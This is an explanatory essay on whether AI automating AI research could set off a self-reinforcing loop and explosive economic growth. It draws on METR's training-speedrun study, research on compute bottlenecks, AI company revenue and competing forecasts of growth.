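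A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how hard it can be to find more improvements after the easy ones have been made. According to The Decoder, people had cut the training time by a factor of 33 in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of work, which puts the total at roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. METR then let six AI models each spend up to $10,000 on improving the already fast version, and they made only small contributions.

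Those models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer agents may do better. Even so, AI may speed up only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a training process with two parts, of which AI improves only one. If each part takes half the computing, perfecting one at most doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain requires AI to improve the other. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI's help would then bring a temporary spurt of growth, as the file and chisel did.

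METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about possible limits several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion.

### Whether software could improve without more chips

People disagree most about a loop in which AI researchers keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that such a loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research itself.

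Whether AI that helps build AI is such a loop depends on the return to research. Suppose AI does all the research, and algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling research effort makes algorithms more than twice as efficient, each round of improvement is faster than the last. In Cunningham's calculation the return is about 1, meaning that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency, so the loop is almost exactly at the threshold. If the new researchers are also cleverer, the loop passes it.

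But researchers also need computing for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, as in the earlier formula that capped output at 2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double research effort, and the loop would fade.

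Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether staff and computing can substitute for each other, based on how AI companies had combined them. They found that the two were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models. So the answer depends on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a huge AI model. If it can, better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments, but if every idea needs a test at full size, better algorithms help much less.

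Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on growing computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, in which

ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further has no effect until there are more chips.

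The stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. While the stock is growing, no one can observe a loop that runs on software alone, but the loop also doesn't yet have to run without additional computing.

### From AI research to the rest of the economy

To change the world's growth rate, AI has to improve more than AI research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Such a gap would arise if coding had been a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest had not sped up. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent.

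Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the same argument about the whole economy. If tasks are complements, the tasks people still do limit output, however well machines do the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, an economy at that limit could keep growing by about 11 per cent a year only if machines took over a tenth of the remaining slow tasks every year.

Sales give a first hint about how easily AI substitutes for other inputs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate that the price of a given amount of AI work at a given quality fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and late 2026. Leading AI companies' revenue still grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If AI had strongly complemented everything else, its share of spending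 should have fallen as it got cheaper. But the effect of lower prices is hard to separate from the effects of new customers and better models. Anthropic, for example, earned more than 80 per cent of its latest quarterly revenue from models less than six months old.

AI sales are still tiny beside the world economy. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts world output last year at $118 trillion. Anthropic's revenue, scaled up to a full year, is about 0.04 per cent of that. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, down from 145 per cent in the second. If it somehow kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, it would equal 1 per cent of world output in a little over two years and 10 per cent in just under four. Revenue also includes the cost of chips and electricity that other companies supply, so it overstates what Anthropic itself adds to output.

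Davidson's 2021 report explains how AI could get round the slow tasks. If AI could do nearly all work, companies could use extra output to build more AI workers, who would produce both goods and ideas. That would restore the old loop from output to people to ideas, which broke when families had fewer children. The loop would also run much faster than before, because nobody can double the number of human researchers in seven months. The two arguments are compatible, since Jones and Tonetti describe an economy in which some tasks still need people and Davidson describes one in which almost none do. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson about how long the transition would take.

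### What growth figures show so far

No one has yet shown that AI has changed the growth rate of a whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes AI's measured contribution to output as small compared with the models' measured abilities. It cites Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

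The loop could still be strong. Like the small, fast-growing sector in the earlier example, AI could grow rapidly for years before it had much effect on the total.

Growth figures could also overstate AI's effect on productivity. Building data centres adds to output while the construction lasts, whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive. A rise in output per worker outside the AI industry would be better evidence, especially if it came first to firms and countries that adopted AI early.

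The tests that show faster progress may also be a poor guide to such firms. They consist mostly of tasks that are easy to grade, and AI may improve at programming and mathematics long before it improves at managing a hospital. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grows slowly. An acceleration of this kind would pass the test of loop gain but not the test of reach.

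### What each position now predicts

Hanson would expect world growth to stay near its present rate until machines can replace most human labour, and then to jump within a few years. He would also expect improvements to leak between companies, and so far he looks right about that. Epoch AI estimates, according to Hürriyet Daily News, that models anyone can download lag the best private ones by only about four months.

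Yudkowsky would expect the pace of AI research to keep rising as AI does more of the work, perhaps with little warning in world output. METR's finding fits this view but is only weak evidence for it, because a loop with a gain of 0.5 also speeds up at first. He would also expect a four-month lag to leave followers further behind as progress gets faster.

Roodman would expect growth to climb gradually once output can again be used to add researchers, with a real chance of a crash along the way. Garfinkel's view implies no such forecast. If the preindustrial record can't show what sets the pace of growth, people should judge AI's effect on growth by evidence about AI itself.

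It will take years of data on world output to tell which of these views is right, but AI companies could provide better evidence sooner. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to publish the computing used to train each model, their numbers of researchers, and how much they spend on AI agents for research. Outsiders could then estimate the loop gain every year. The most revealing time to watch would be when the supply of chips or money starts growing more slowly, because a loop with a gain above 1 would keep accelerating, while one with a gain of 0.5 would slow down with its inputs.

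A company could also test directly whether computing limits progress by giving some teams more agents, some more computing and some both. If extra agents help only the teams that also get extra computing, software improvements alone are unlikely to cause explosive growth. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

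Researchers could test whether the loop reaches beyond AI by tracking what people produce instead of how much code they write. Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR have begun to look at records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Similar records for drugs, materials and machines would show whether faster AI research was speeding up other kinds of invention. If benchmark scores keep rising at twice the old pace while those records and output per worker follow their earlier trends, the loop is narrow. If all of them speed up together, and keep doing so after the growth in computing slows, Hanson's short list would probably need another entry.
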